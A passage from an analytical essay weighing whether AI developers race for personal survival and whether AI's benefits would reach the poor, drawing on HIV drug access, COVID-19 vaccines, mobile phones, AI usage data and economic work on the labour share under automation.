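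James Hughes and Eli Sennesh discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They had already attacked the thesis in an essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which argues that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They have a point about the history of the ideas. But Gebru and Torres are mainly making a claim about the people who set the goals of AI companies and fund them, and the existence of left-wing transhumanists without money doesn't refute that claim.

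Even if the thesis is correct, it only partly supports the lifeboat argument. Longtermists ask people to work for trillions of strangers in the far future rather than to save themselves. The more personal hopes come from transhumanism. Bostrom, for instance, is a customer of Alcor, a company that freezes people's bodies in case future doctors can revive them.

Adam Becker's version of the charge is closer to the lifeboat argument. *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes a faith in salvation through technology that promises an escape from death and also gives billionaires a moral reason to keep expanding their businesses. The faith would then be partly an excuse for what they want anyway. If Becker is right, we would expect leaders to ignore the demands of this faith whenever they threaten their business. According to Globaia, Musk founded xAI three months after he signed an open letter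 calling for a pause in AI development. This fits Becker's account, but fear of being left behind would explain it just as well.

### The race and estimates of its danger

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider why someone might keep building dangerous AI without being driven by an ideology or a wish for long life. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger. If she resigned, OpenAI would carry on without her, and if OpenAI closed, Google would carry on. If she stayed, she would earn a six- or seven-figure salary and might share in the fame and power if AI did not kill everyone.

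A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose her work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and she would otherwise live another 40 years. Her own expected loss is about 21 minutes of life, which almost any salary would outweigh. But across eight billion people, the same increase in risk means an expected loss of 8,000 lives. She can be entirely selfish, with no interest in immortality, and still help impose a large risk on everyone else.

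Yudkowsky and Soares find some truth in this explanation and quote Musk's remark in 2025 that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. But they don't think it is the main reason for what most laboratories do. They give more weight to ordinary self-deception, citing Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. They also suspect that the people who really understood the danger did not start AI companies. They had spoken to several of the founders beforehand and advised them against their plans, so they have some direct knowledge but are not neutral.

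The published estimates of risk seem surprisingly high if self-interest shaped them. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit. He would be unlikely to give such an estimate if he wanted to hide the danger. It could still be too low, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but they think so because they have a much gloomier view of the technology.

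A better test would follow the same people over time. If self-interest distorts judgement, their estimates should fall after they take a job or receive shares. If selection is at work, their estimates should already differ from those of other experts before they join. But a fall could come from money or rivalry as easily as from the hope of a longer life. To isolate the effect of that hope, a researcher would have to show that older people gave lower estimates than younger colleagues with the same expertise and financial stake.

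Altman's public statements show why it is hard to interpret a change in what a developer says about AI risk. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he left this threat out when he spoke to Congress in 2023 and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He may have become less worried, or he may have chosen topics that would interest legislators and alarm them less. A chief executive who wanted only to protect his company's profits might also have left the threat out.

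People can also become used to danger without gaining anything from it. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, anaesthetists lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, a rate that looked good compared with the other risks of surgery. Then they adopted simple monitoring standards, and the death rate fell about a hundredfold. They had tolerated the earlier rate, which neither made them richer nor extended their lives, because they had stopped seeing it as something they could change.

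### Does a selfish motive make the project wrong?

Judging a claim true or false by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about danger in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another page on their book's website. An executive might profit from talking about the risk of extinction, but that doesn't affect whether the risk is real. The same is true of benefits, because a cheap cure helps patients even if its maker was thinking only of himself.

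Both sides of the TESCREAL dispute risk the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin. A link between AGI and eugenics does not show that AGI is dangerous or unjust. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's attacks on millenarianism, the belief in a coming perfect age, to theological debates of the early to mid-twentieth century, but this does not refute them. An idea's origin can still suggest where to look for faults. If eugenicists devised a measure of intelligence, that is a good reason to check it for racial bias, but it does not prove that the measure is biased.

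Self-interest often serves other people because the selfish person needs them as customers or shares their losses. A drug company must sell a cure to profit from it, and an AI developer who would die in a catastrophe has a strong reason to prevent one. But the developer's interests only partly match the public's. He may gain far more from success than they would, and so accept a gamble that they would refuse. In 2025 Musk said he expected AI to be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", though few people would accept the danger in exchange for the chance to watch.

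The better argument from motive is about trust. A doctor who owns shares in a company whose drug she is testing has a conflict of interest, however honest she is, because the shares could influence her judgement without her noticing. The usual precautions require no proof that she is corrupt and do not imply that the drug is bad. Medical institutions commonly require her to disclose the shares. In many large trials, an independent committee also reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

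For the same reason, founders whose shares are worth billions should not be the only judges of how much risk is acceptable. This argument is much easier to defend than step 2 because it does not require knowing what AI leaders secretly want. It also applies to the altruistic employees Zarkesh described, since people who want their company to stay ahead have a reason to hope that the risk is low.

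Outside checks are harder to design for AI than for drugs. A drug's sponsor usually gains if the drug looks safe, but an AI company might play down the danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to make its product seem powerful. An outsider therefore cannot correct the company's estimate just by assuming the danger is greater than stated, and someone independent has to examine the system itself. Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do everything has no defined job to test it against, so nobody can test it properly. Meta advertised its Galactica model for tasks from summarising papers to solving mathematical problems, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense with it. But Gebru and Torres's conclusion is too strong, because evaluators can test a general system for a particular danger, such as the ability to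 break into computers, though a good result is little evidence about dangers they did not think to test for.

Critics of AI development also have private interests. Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their reputations on a prediction of disaster and would be embarrassed to withdraw it. If they are wrong and governments follow their advice, people whom AI might have cured could die because of the delay. The case for slowing down therefore needs independent scrutiny too.

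The wish to survive calls for the same precaution as the doctor's shares. A researcher with a fatal disease may work harder on a cure than anyone else, which is a good reason to let her work on it. She may also accept side effects that a patient with a milder case would refuse, so somebody else should decide when the trial has become too dangerous to continue.

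## How new medicines and technologies reach people, and who waits

Rich countries usually get new medicines and machines first, and poorer countries get them some years later. To defend step 3 of the lifeboat argument, that the benefits of advanced AI will reach few people, a critic therefore has to show that everyone else would wait a very long time, or forever, and not just that the rich would benefit first. The histories of HIV drugs, COVID-19 vaccines and mobile phones give some idea of how long such waits last and what ends them.

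### What decides who gets a treatment

Price is the most obvious barrier, and the price of a drug often has little to do with what it costs to make. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and until it expires the owner can stop others from selling the drug. After that, or once the owner licenses other manufacturers, competition can push the price of a pill close to the cost of making it.

Treatments that require a specialised hospital take longer to become cheap. Casgevy, a gene-editing therapy for sickle-cell disease that British regulators approved in November 2023, has a list price of $2.2 million in the United States. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, send them to a laboratory for editing, destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy and then return the edited cells. Most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals can do this, so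 even a free licence to the patents would help few of them.

A treatment for ageing could be a pill or a cell therapy like Casgevy. If doctors had to replace a patient's cells every few years, the shortage of clinics and trained staff could keep most people from getting the treatment long after its patents expired. An AI that could invent the treatment might also find a simpler version, but one may not exist. Regulation could add to the wait, because regulators generally approve drugs for particular diseases and do not treat ageing as one. Public insurers might therefore refuse to pay for a drug that healthy people took to stay young.

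Governments can also restrict AI itself. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. A company may also keep its most capable system from the public because the system could help someone build a weapon. These limits apply to AI systems rather than to what they produce, so a country that could not buy the chips could still import a drug designed with them.

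### HIV drugs

From 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, turned a fatal infection into a manageable one for patients in rich countries. In 2000, fewer than 1 per cent of people with HIV in low- and middle-income countries had treatment, according to a statement from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS, quoted in Health-e News (2015). By early that year, a pilot scheme that had negotiated a price of $7,200 per patient a year had treated only about 4,000 people in three countries.

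The price fell sharply soon afterwards. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's supply of three drugs to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a person, and to governments for $600. The Advocate (2001) reported that the same combination cost $10,400 in the United States. The patent holders had already agreed to discounts of 60 to 90 per cent for some African countries, but their drugs still cost more than Cipla's. Indian law let Cipla copy medicines that other countries protected by patent.

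Open Philanthropy's *A Dollar A Day* attributes the fall in the price of antiretroviral medicines to three successive efforts. Activists persuaded drug companies to offer charitable prices to pilot projects, which cut the yearly cost from more than $15,000 to about $1,000 between 2000 and 2001. The deliberate creation of a market for generic drugs (copies sold without the brand name) cut it to about $350 by 2003, and further intervention in that market cut it to $140 by 2005. UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021) gives a much higher figure for 2003, about $1,200 in low- and middle-income countries, probably because many buyers paid more than the lowest price on offer. By 2018 most combinations in common use cost less than $100 a year in sub-Saharan Africa.

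Treatment spread much more slowly than the price fell. The Global Commission on HIV and the Law (2015) put the number of people on treatment at 700,000 in 2000 and 15.8 million in 2015. It took until 2016 for more than half of all people with HIV to be on treatment, two decades after the drugs had transformed care in rich countries. Even when the drugs cost $350 a year, somebody had to pay for them, test people for the virus and staff the clinics. Some governments also delayed treatment. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that his government's delay in providing treatment led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

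HIV treatment still does not reach everyone with the virus. UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) reports that 32.1 million of the 41 million people with HIV were on treatment in 2025, and that there were 570,000 deaths that year. Almost half of all children with HIV had no treatment, according to EATG's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). Progress also depends on money that donors can withdraw. Spending on HIV in low- and middle-income countries, adjusted for inflation, fell from $18.8 billion to $17.6 billion in the latest year of UNAIDS (2026) data. The journalist Jennifer Rigby reported that the number of people on treatment still grew, but by 2.7 per cent rather than the usual 4 per cent or so.

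A new drug for ageing could not follow quite the same route. India began granting patents on medicines themselves in 2005, under World Trade Organization rules, so to copy a drug invented today, a company like Cipla would need the patent owner's permission or a compulsory licence, by which a government overrides the patent.

Permission to make copies can come early, however. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months at a time, won American approval in June 2025 at a list price of about $28,000 a year. Its maker, Gilead, had already licensed six manufacturers to sell copies in 120 mostly poorer countries, and two groups of funders then arranged a price of about $40 a year from 2027. Eswatini and Zambia received their first doses in November 2025. But the licence left out several middle-income countries, including Brazil, where people had taken part in the trials.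 Under arrangements like this, patients may wait longest in countries that are too rich to qualify for help but can't afford the full price.

### COVID-19 vaccines

At first, the main shortage in COVID-19 vaccination was of doses. By the time Britain gave its first dose outside a trial, on 8 December 2020, rich countries had ordered most of the early supply. In April 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that more than 700 million doses had been given worldwide, over 87 per cent of them in high- and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2 per cent in low-income ones. Almost one in four people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in 500 in low-income countries.

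COVAX, an international scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines for everyone, could not obtain enough doses. It aimed to deliver 2 billion by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half of that. It relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and the Indian government held back exports from March to November that year while the country's own population fell ill. Low prices and donor money did little to help while governments of countries with vaccine factories kept the doses for their own people.

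About one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2022. Supply then improved, but many health services had trouble distributing doses before they expired, and demand fell as the emergency passed. Coverage levelled off at about a third of people in low-income countries, compared with roughly four-fifths in high-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its people by the end of 2021.

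The vaccine case is worse for latecomers than the HIV case in one respect, because many people in poor countries never got a dose. A vaccine against an epidemic loses much of its value once the worst is over, so buyers and donors lose interest. But people would still want a treatment for ageing thirty years after its invention, so manufacturers would have a lasting reason to find ways to make it more cheaply.

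### How unequal lives are already

Lifespans differ widely even without any treatment for ageing. In 2025 the WHO reported a 33-year gap in life expectancy between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked countries. In the United States, the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2014 the richest 1 per cent of men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent. For women, the gap was 10.1 years. Over the same period, life expectancy rose by more than two years for the richest 5 per cent of Americans and hardly at all for the poorest 5 per cent.

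Unequal access to medicine explains only part of these gaps. Chetty and colleagues found that, among poor Americans, differences in life expectancy between places were much more closely correlated with smoking and other habits than with access to medical care. In the poorest countries, many deaths come from infections and complications of birth that doctors have known for decades how to prevent. A drug that keeps people young at 90 does not help someone who dies of tuberculosis at 40. Advanced AI might help such patients by making diagnosis cheaper, but much of what they need already exists and has not reached them.

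### Mobile phones

Mobile phones spread through poor countries with much less help from donors. Sub-Saharan Africa had fewer than 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000, about 45 in 2010 and more than 70 by 2015. The United States had passed 45 in about 2001, so the region was about nine years behind in 2010. These figures overstate the number of people with phones, because many people keep several SIM cards, but the growth was still large. Landlines in the region never got far beyond 2 per 100 people.

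The difference came from how companies could sell the service. One mast could serve thousands of customers, who bought second-hand handsets and prepaid for calls in very small amounts. Companies could profit from serving people who earned a few dollars a day, so they had a reason to seek them out. Most Africans never got a landline, but lost little by this once mobile phones arrived.

An AI system that answers questions over a phone has some of the same advantages, and many people who might use it already own one. Other AI products may lack these advantages. A woman can learn from a chatbot that her child probably has pneumonia, but she still needs a clinic with antibiotics.

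### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, which produces text, images or code. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from Key4biz's *L’Italia al 26° posto per l’uso dell’AI generativa secondo Microsoft*. "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

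| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the North is pulling further ahead, and the gap in percentage points has grown in every period. But the share of people using AI in the North has stayed at about 1.75 times the share in the South, so use has grown at almost the same rate in both. If use in the South keeps rising by 0.8 points a quarter, it will reach the North's early 2025 level around mid-2028. That would be a delay of roughly three years, far shorter than for HIV drugs.

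Much of the gap in AI use comes from unequal access to older technologies. According to Microsoft, 90.1 per cent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. About 31 per cent of people online in the North and 23 per cent in the South would therefore have used AI in the first quarter of 2026. If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and 23 per cent of them still used AI, use in the South would rise to about 21 per cent, closing nearly half the gap. This is a rough calculation, since the internet figures cover people of all ages.

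The poorest countries are also further behind than averages for the whole South suggest. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in 2025 that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries were online, compared with 23 per cent in low-income ones. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. It also finds low use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, even after allowing for income and internet access, and links this to their languages, in which AI developers have little text to train on.

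Developers can remove the language barrier without building power stations. South Korea's share of AI users rose by 43 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft links the growth there and in Japan partly to models becoming much better in Korean and Japanese. But both countries are rich and have a great deal of written text, so a speaker of Chichewa in Malawi may wait longer for similar improvements.

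The estimates are uncertain. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases them on anonymous records of activity on Microsoft products, adjusted for how many people have computers and phones in each of 147 economies. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Some newer AI services are also missing, and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft expects China's figure in particular to rise when it includes more of them. That would narrow the gap between North and South if China is counted in the South, as it usually is.

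Microsoft's method counts anyone who used AI at least once in the period as a user, so a programmer who works with AI all day counts the same as a student who tried it once. Anthropic's figures are better for measuring how much people use AI, though they cover only its own chatbot, Claude. Anthropic's index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

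Income predicts much of this difference. Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent more income per person tends to have a score about 0.7 per cent higher, so a country ten times as rich would have about five times as much use per person. A later report from Anthropic (2026) compared August with November 2025 and found no evidence that the gap between countries was narrowing or widening. Over the same months, use was evening out between American states, perhaps quickly enough to equalise within two to five years, though three months is a short period for such a forecast.

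The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reported that India ranked second in the world for total Claude use but 101st of 116 countries for use per working-age person. More than 45 per cent of the tasks Indians gave Claude were typical of software jobs. Claude is especially popular with programmers everywhere, so these figures probably exaggerate how unevenly people use AI in general.

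### The falling price of AI

The price of AI of a given standard has fallen far faster than the price of HIV drugs did. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. It became almost three hundred times cheaper in less than two years, while HIV drugs took about 14 years, from 2000 to 2014, to become a hundred times cheaper, according to the UNAIDS statement that Health-e News quoted. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

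The newest and most capable systems do not become cheap in the same way, because their developers keep replacing them with others that need more computing power. A chatbot's basic paid plan commonly costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. Based on income figures in The Indian Express, that is about 9 per cent of the average income in India and less than 0.3 per cent of the average in the United States. A plan at $200 a month would take almost nine-tenths of the average Indian income. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India at 399 rupees a month, less than $5, much as drug companies charge less in poor countries.

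Being able to afford only last year's AI is very different from being unable to get last year's medicine. An older model is good enough to help a pupil with algebra, and she loses little if another pupil has a newer one. But a small company with an older model may lose a great deal if its rivals have the newest. The price trend is therefore good evidence that most people will be able to use capable AI, but weaker evidence that they will keep their economic position when others have something better.

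### What the public expects

In 2013 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 2,000 American adults on treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. It found that 38 per cent would want the treatments and 56 per cent would not, although 68 per cent thought most other people would. Two-thirds expected only wealthy people to have access, and 79 per cent thought everyone who wanted the treatments should be able to get them. The LessWrong commenter who thought only a scattered minority would eagerly accept a much longer life therefore underestimated the demand, at least for a lifespan of 120 years.

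In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 24 per cent of the American public thought AI would benefit them personally and 43 per cent thought it would harm them. Among people who work on AI or study it, 76 per cent expected to benefit. These experts know more about the technology, but it has also made their jobs more valuable, so their prospects may be a poor guide to other people's.

In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question Claude users in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. One of them, an entrepreneur in Nigeria who had no savings and lived "hand to mouth", hoped AI might offer a way out but added that this still depended on the person using it. Such interviews can show what people who already have access hope for, but the lifeboat argument is mostly about people who have never used AI, and the interviews don't cover their expectations.

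### When a delay is as bad as exclusion

The precedents suggest much more strongly that people will have to wait than that they will be excluded permanently. HIV drugs reached most of the people who needed them, and phones reached nearly every country without anyone planning it. COVID-19 vaccines are a partial exception, since many people never got one. The prediction of delay is fairly strong for a pill or a piece of software and much weaker for a treatment like Casgevy. It also assumes that the pressures that ended earlier delays will still exist. Activists, rival manufacturers and foreign aid made HIV drugs affordable, but they might have less effect if most people had lost their wages and political influence.

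But when a country waits twenty years for a medicine, many of the people who need it die before it arrives, even if the country still benefits in the end. AIDS deaths peaked in 2004, eight years after effective treatment became available in rich countries and three years after Cipla's offer. The treatment programmes later succeeded, but too late for the people who died in those years.

The same point applies to a treatment for ageing, where an older person's chance of receiving it depends heavily on the length of the wait. Suppose a man of about 70 has a 4 per cent chance of dying each year. If the treatment reaches his country three years after its invention, he has an 88 per cent chance of living to receive it. If it takes twenty years, his chance falls to 44 per cent, and the real figure would be lower because the risk of death rises with age. These figures are his access probability,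 which is a person's chance of receiving the benefits if AI development succeeds. His granddaughter of 20 would have a high access probability in either case.

Waiting does even more harm if treatments arrive one after another. Suppose the first adds ten healthy years, and a better one appears within those ten years and adds thirty more. A rich woman of 80 who takes the first has a good chance of living to take the second. A poor woman of the same age who misses the first will probably die before the second is invented, however cheap it later becomes. A ten-year delay in getting the first treatment could therefore shorten her life by forty years.

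## Income and political power if machines replace most labour

Mobile phones spread through poor countries because even people on very low wages could afford a few minutes of calls. People have shared in economic growth largely because employers needed their work and governments needed their taxes. The strongest reason to think AI may differ from earlier technologies is that it could remove those needs. Machines that could do almost any job would make most goods cheaper, but they could also take away the incomes people use to buy them.

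### When income follows ownership

Income from producing goods and services goes to workers as wages, or to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and land, as profits, rent and interest. Economists call the workers' part the labour share. In rich countries it has long been about 60 per cent or somewhat more.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Machines then replace most workers, output grows tenfold to 1,000, and labour's share of income falls to 5 per cent. Total wages fall from 60 to 50, while capital income rises from 40 to 950. If wages fall evenly, a family that lives on wages alone becomes a sixth poorer in an economy ten times as rich. It could complain that it had been harmed, as well as denied a share of the gains.

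A smaller fall in the labour share would have the opposite effect on that family. Total wages would stay at 60 if the share fell to 6 per cent, and would rise fivefold to 300 if it fell only to 30 per cent, half its original level.

The economist Philip Trammell and the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the labour share would fall almost to zero if machines could do all human work. Their argument depends on how easily capital can replace workers. A workshop with ten carpenters and forty hammers would gain much more from another carpenter than from another hammer. Similarly, as long as machines need people, adding machines lowers the return on each one and raises wages.

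Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily machines can replace workers. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. In the original economy, owners receive 40 per cent of income. If capital per worker doubles and the elasticity is one-half, the return on a machine relative to wages falls to a quarter of its former level, and the owners' share drops to 25 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, this relative return falls by only about 30 per cent, and the owners' share rises to almost 49 per cent.

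The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has almost certainly been below 1 in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that strongly supports this for the United States. They therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim in 2013 that capital accumulation had always tended to widen inequality. But robots that could build, run and repair other robots would not need human workers, so the elasticity would rise above 1 and Piketty's claim would become true.

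Income would then depend mostly on ownership, which is far more unequal than pay. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households held in 2023, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. If capital income in the example followed the same pattern and everyone earned the same wage, the income of the richest 1 per cent would rise from about 22 units to 514. The poorer half's income would rise only from 30.4 units to 34.5, and its part of total income would fall from 30 per cent to less than 4. Anyone in that half who owned no shares would lose income. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares.

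Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after that, because the rich save a larger share of their income and can buy into private companies that ordinary investors cannot. If two equal fortunes grew at 10 and 12 per cent a year, the second would be about 2.5 times as large after fifty years. Until now, new entrepreneurs have kept overtaking people with old fortunes, but they could not if AI systems owned by the existing rich started the new businesses.

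Their point about poor countries matters more for the lifeboat argument, because most people live in them. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment could quickly make their many workers more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, this advantage would disappear, and a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had. Oil and minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

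### How far the labour share might fall

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that owners could end up with a much larger share of income but doubts that they would get nearly all of it. For capital to grow without limit, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its own loss of value and give savers the return they want. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year, mostly because better hardware comes out, and that savers want about 3 per cent. Each new machine would then have to earn 33 per cent of its value a year, however many machines already existed. If returns dropped below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps with owners receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income. In the example, wages would total between 200 and 300, making workers several times richer than before.

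Albrecht is right that capital's share of income can rise without approaching 100 per cent. He is less convincing when he treats machines that can replace people in every task as an extreme assumption, because AI companies are trying to build something close to that. If a robot could clean an office as well as a person for $2 an hour, employers would have no business reason to pay a cleaner more.

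Wages might not fall even if labour's share of income dropped to near zero. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, notes that wages rise in the simplest models, because people remain relatively better at some tasks than at others and can trade with the owners of robots. Similarly, Italians receive a small part of the world's income but earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth. Trammell also thinks wages could fall to zero, for instance if dealing with a human took time that customers would rather spend on something better.

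Some economists expect people to keep paying for human work because a human does it. Alex Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago who is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the relational sector in *What will be scarce?*. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art. He cites farming as a precedent, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on other things, which created new jobs for the children of former farm workers.

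Imas also cites an experiment in which he and a colleague asked people to bid for art prints. When people believed that only one copy existed, rather than many, they valued a human-made print 44 per cent more, but an AI-made print only 21 per cent more. He concludes that people want things that others cannot have, and that human work supplies these better than machines do. American household spending fits his argument. The richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much higher for restaurants, entertainment and education.

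Trammell shows how even a mild taste for human work could keep the labour share high. In his model, a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one, but prices follow the value of one more unit. For machine-made goods, that value is 10e^−K, which shrinks very fast as K grows. If L stays at 1, people spend about 9 per cent of their income on human work when K is 1, about 52 per cent when K is 5 and almost 99 per cent when K is 10.

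He nevertheless expects the labour share to fall, because inventors keep adding new kinds of machine-made goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had all the horses, cheese and tents they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. People became hundreds of times richer, but they bought new goods such as cars and smartphones, and they still spend almost nothing on singers. AI could speed up such inventions. Some very rich people would also rather own more capital than hire more cooks, and since they save the most, their tastes would gradually dominate spending.

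Imas concedes that labour's share of income may shrink and claims only that the relational sector will remain substantial in rich countries, but his evidence doesn't establish even that. He points out that education, care and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, but parents pay for teachers largely because no machine can yet look after a class of seven-year-olds. We don't know how many would pay extra for a human once a machine could do it, and bids for art prints are a poor guide. He also warns that his argument works less well for developing countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

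### Jobs and wages so far

AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. The Budget Lab at Yale compares how quickly Americans' mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT appeared with how quickly it changed when computers and the internet arrived. Imas cited this work in a June interview with Patel and said that "you really have to squint to see anything happening". He added that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs was higher than at any time except around 2000.

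The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work by mid-2025, after allowing for changes affecting whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such fall. Imas described a weaker version of this pattern among programmers. Junior jobs were still growing, but more slowly than before, while demand for senior programmers had, if anything, risen. These findings are compatible with high overall employment because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labour force.

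Figures for the labour share are harder to interpret. Trammell and Patel report that the capital share had recently reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming, above its historical range of 20 to 40 per cent. But Imas says that some economists attribute the apparent fall in the labour share to changes in accounting, and that one paper using a consistent method found no fall. The decline that others see began decades before ChatGPT.

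None of this settles what would happen if machines could do nearly everything. When AI takes over nine of a worker's ten tasks, she can spend all her time on the tenth, and her employer may hire more people like her if the product becomes cheaper and sells well. Her job is safe until a machine can do the tenth task too. Employment could therefore remain high until shortly before it collapsed. It also might never collapse, just as it didn't after the economist David Ricardo warned in the early nineteenth century that machines would put people out of work.

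Trammell suggests measuring the labour that goes into a product along its whole supply chain, including the labour that made the machines. On that measure, capital's share of American computers and electronics has stayed at about 50 per cent, even though many factories have few workers. A share approaching 100 per cent for some major product would be much better evidence of full automation than a bad year for graduate employment.

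Workers could also lose a good deal without a collapse in employment. American telephone companies gradually replaced their operators with automatic switches between about 1920 and 1940. Imas told Patel that most of the operators found other jobs but earned less. Imas considers a slow loss like this among the worst outcomes politically, because governments respond quickly to a sudden rise in unemployment but may hardly notice a gradual fall in pay.

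### Would wealth ranks freeze?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a scenario in which each person's share of wealth stays fixed. It assumes that everyone has equally good AI investment advice and so earns the same return, and that AI does all the work of founding companies, so nobody can increase their share by having a good idea. Trammell and Patel instead expect the wealth gap to widen because the rich will keep earning higher returns.

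Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that wealth rankings would stay fixed. Some rich people might divide their money among a great many children. More importantly, the wealth of ordinary people could diverge. He imagines that everyone receives $50,000 a year from the government and that investments grow a thousandfold in the first year, a figure invented for illustration. A woman who saves half her payment has $25 million a year later, while her neighbour who spent everything has only his next payment. The example shows how much would depend on having something to invest in the first few years. Over centuries, the largest gap might be between everyone who was alive at the start and people born later.

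It also assumes that the government pays everyone. Alexander was replying to an essay by the writer Rudolf Laine. Laine later added a note to one version of the essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, explaining that he worried mainly about society losing its incentives to care about people at all, and less about the gap between rich and poor.

### Why rulers might stop providing for people

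In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and large companies look after people because people bring in money through their work and taxes, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that depends on income tax gains from good schools because educated workers earn more. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, schools would only cost it money. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have an economic reason to pay those teachers.

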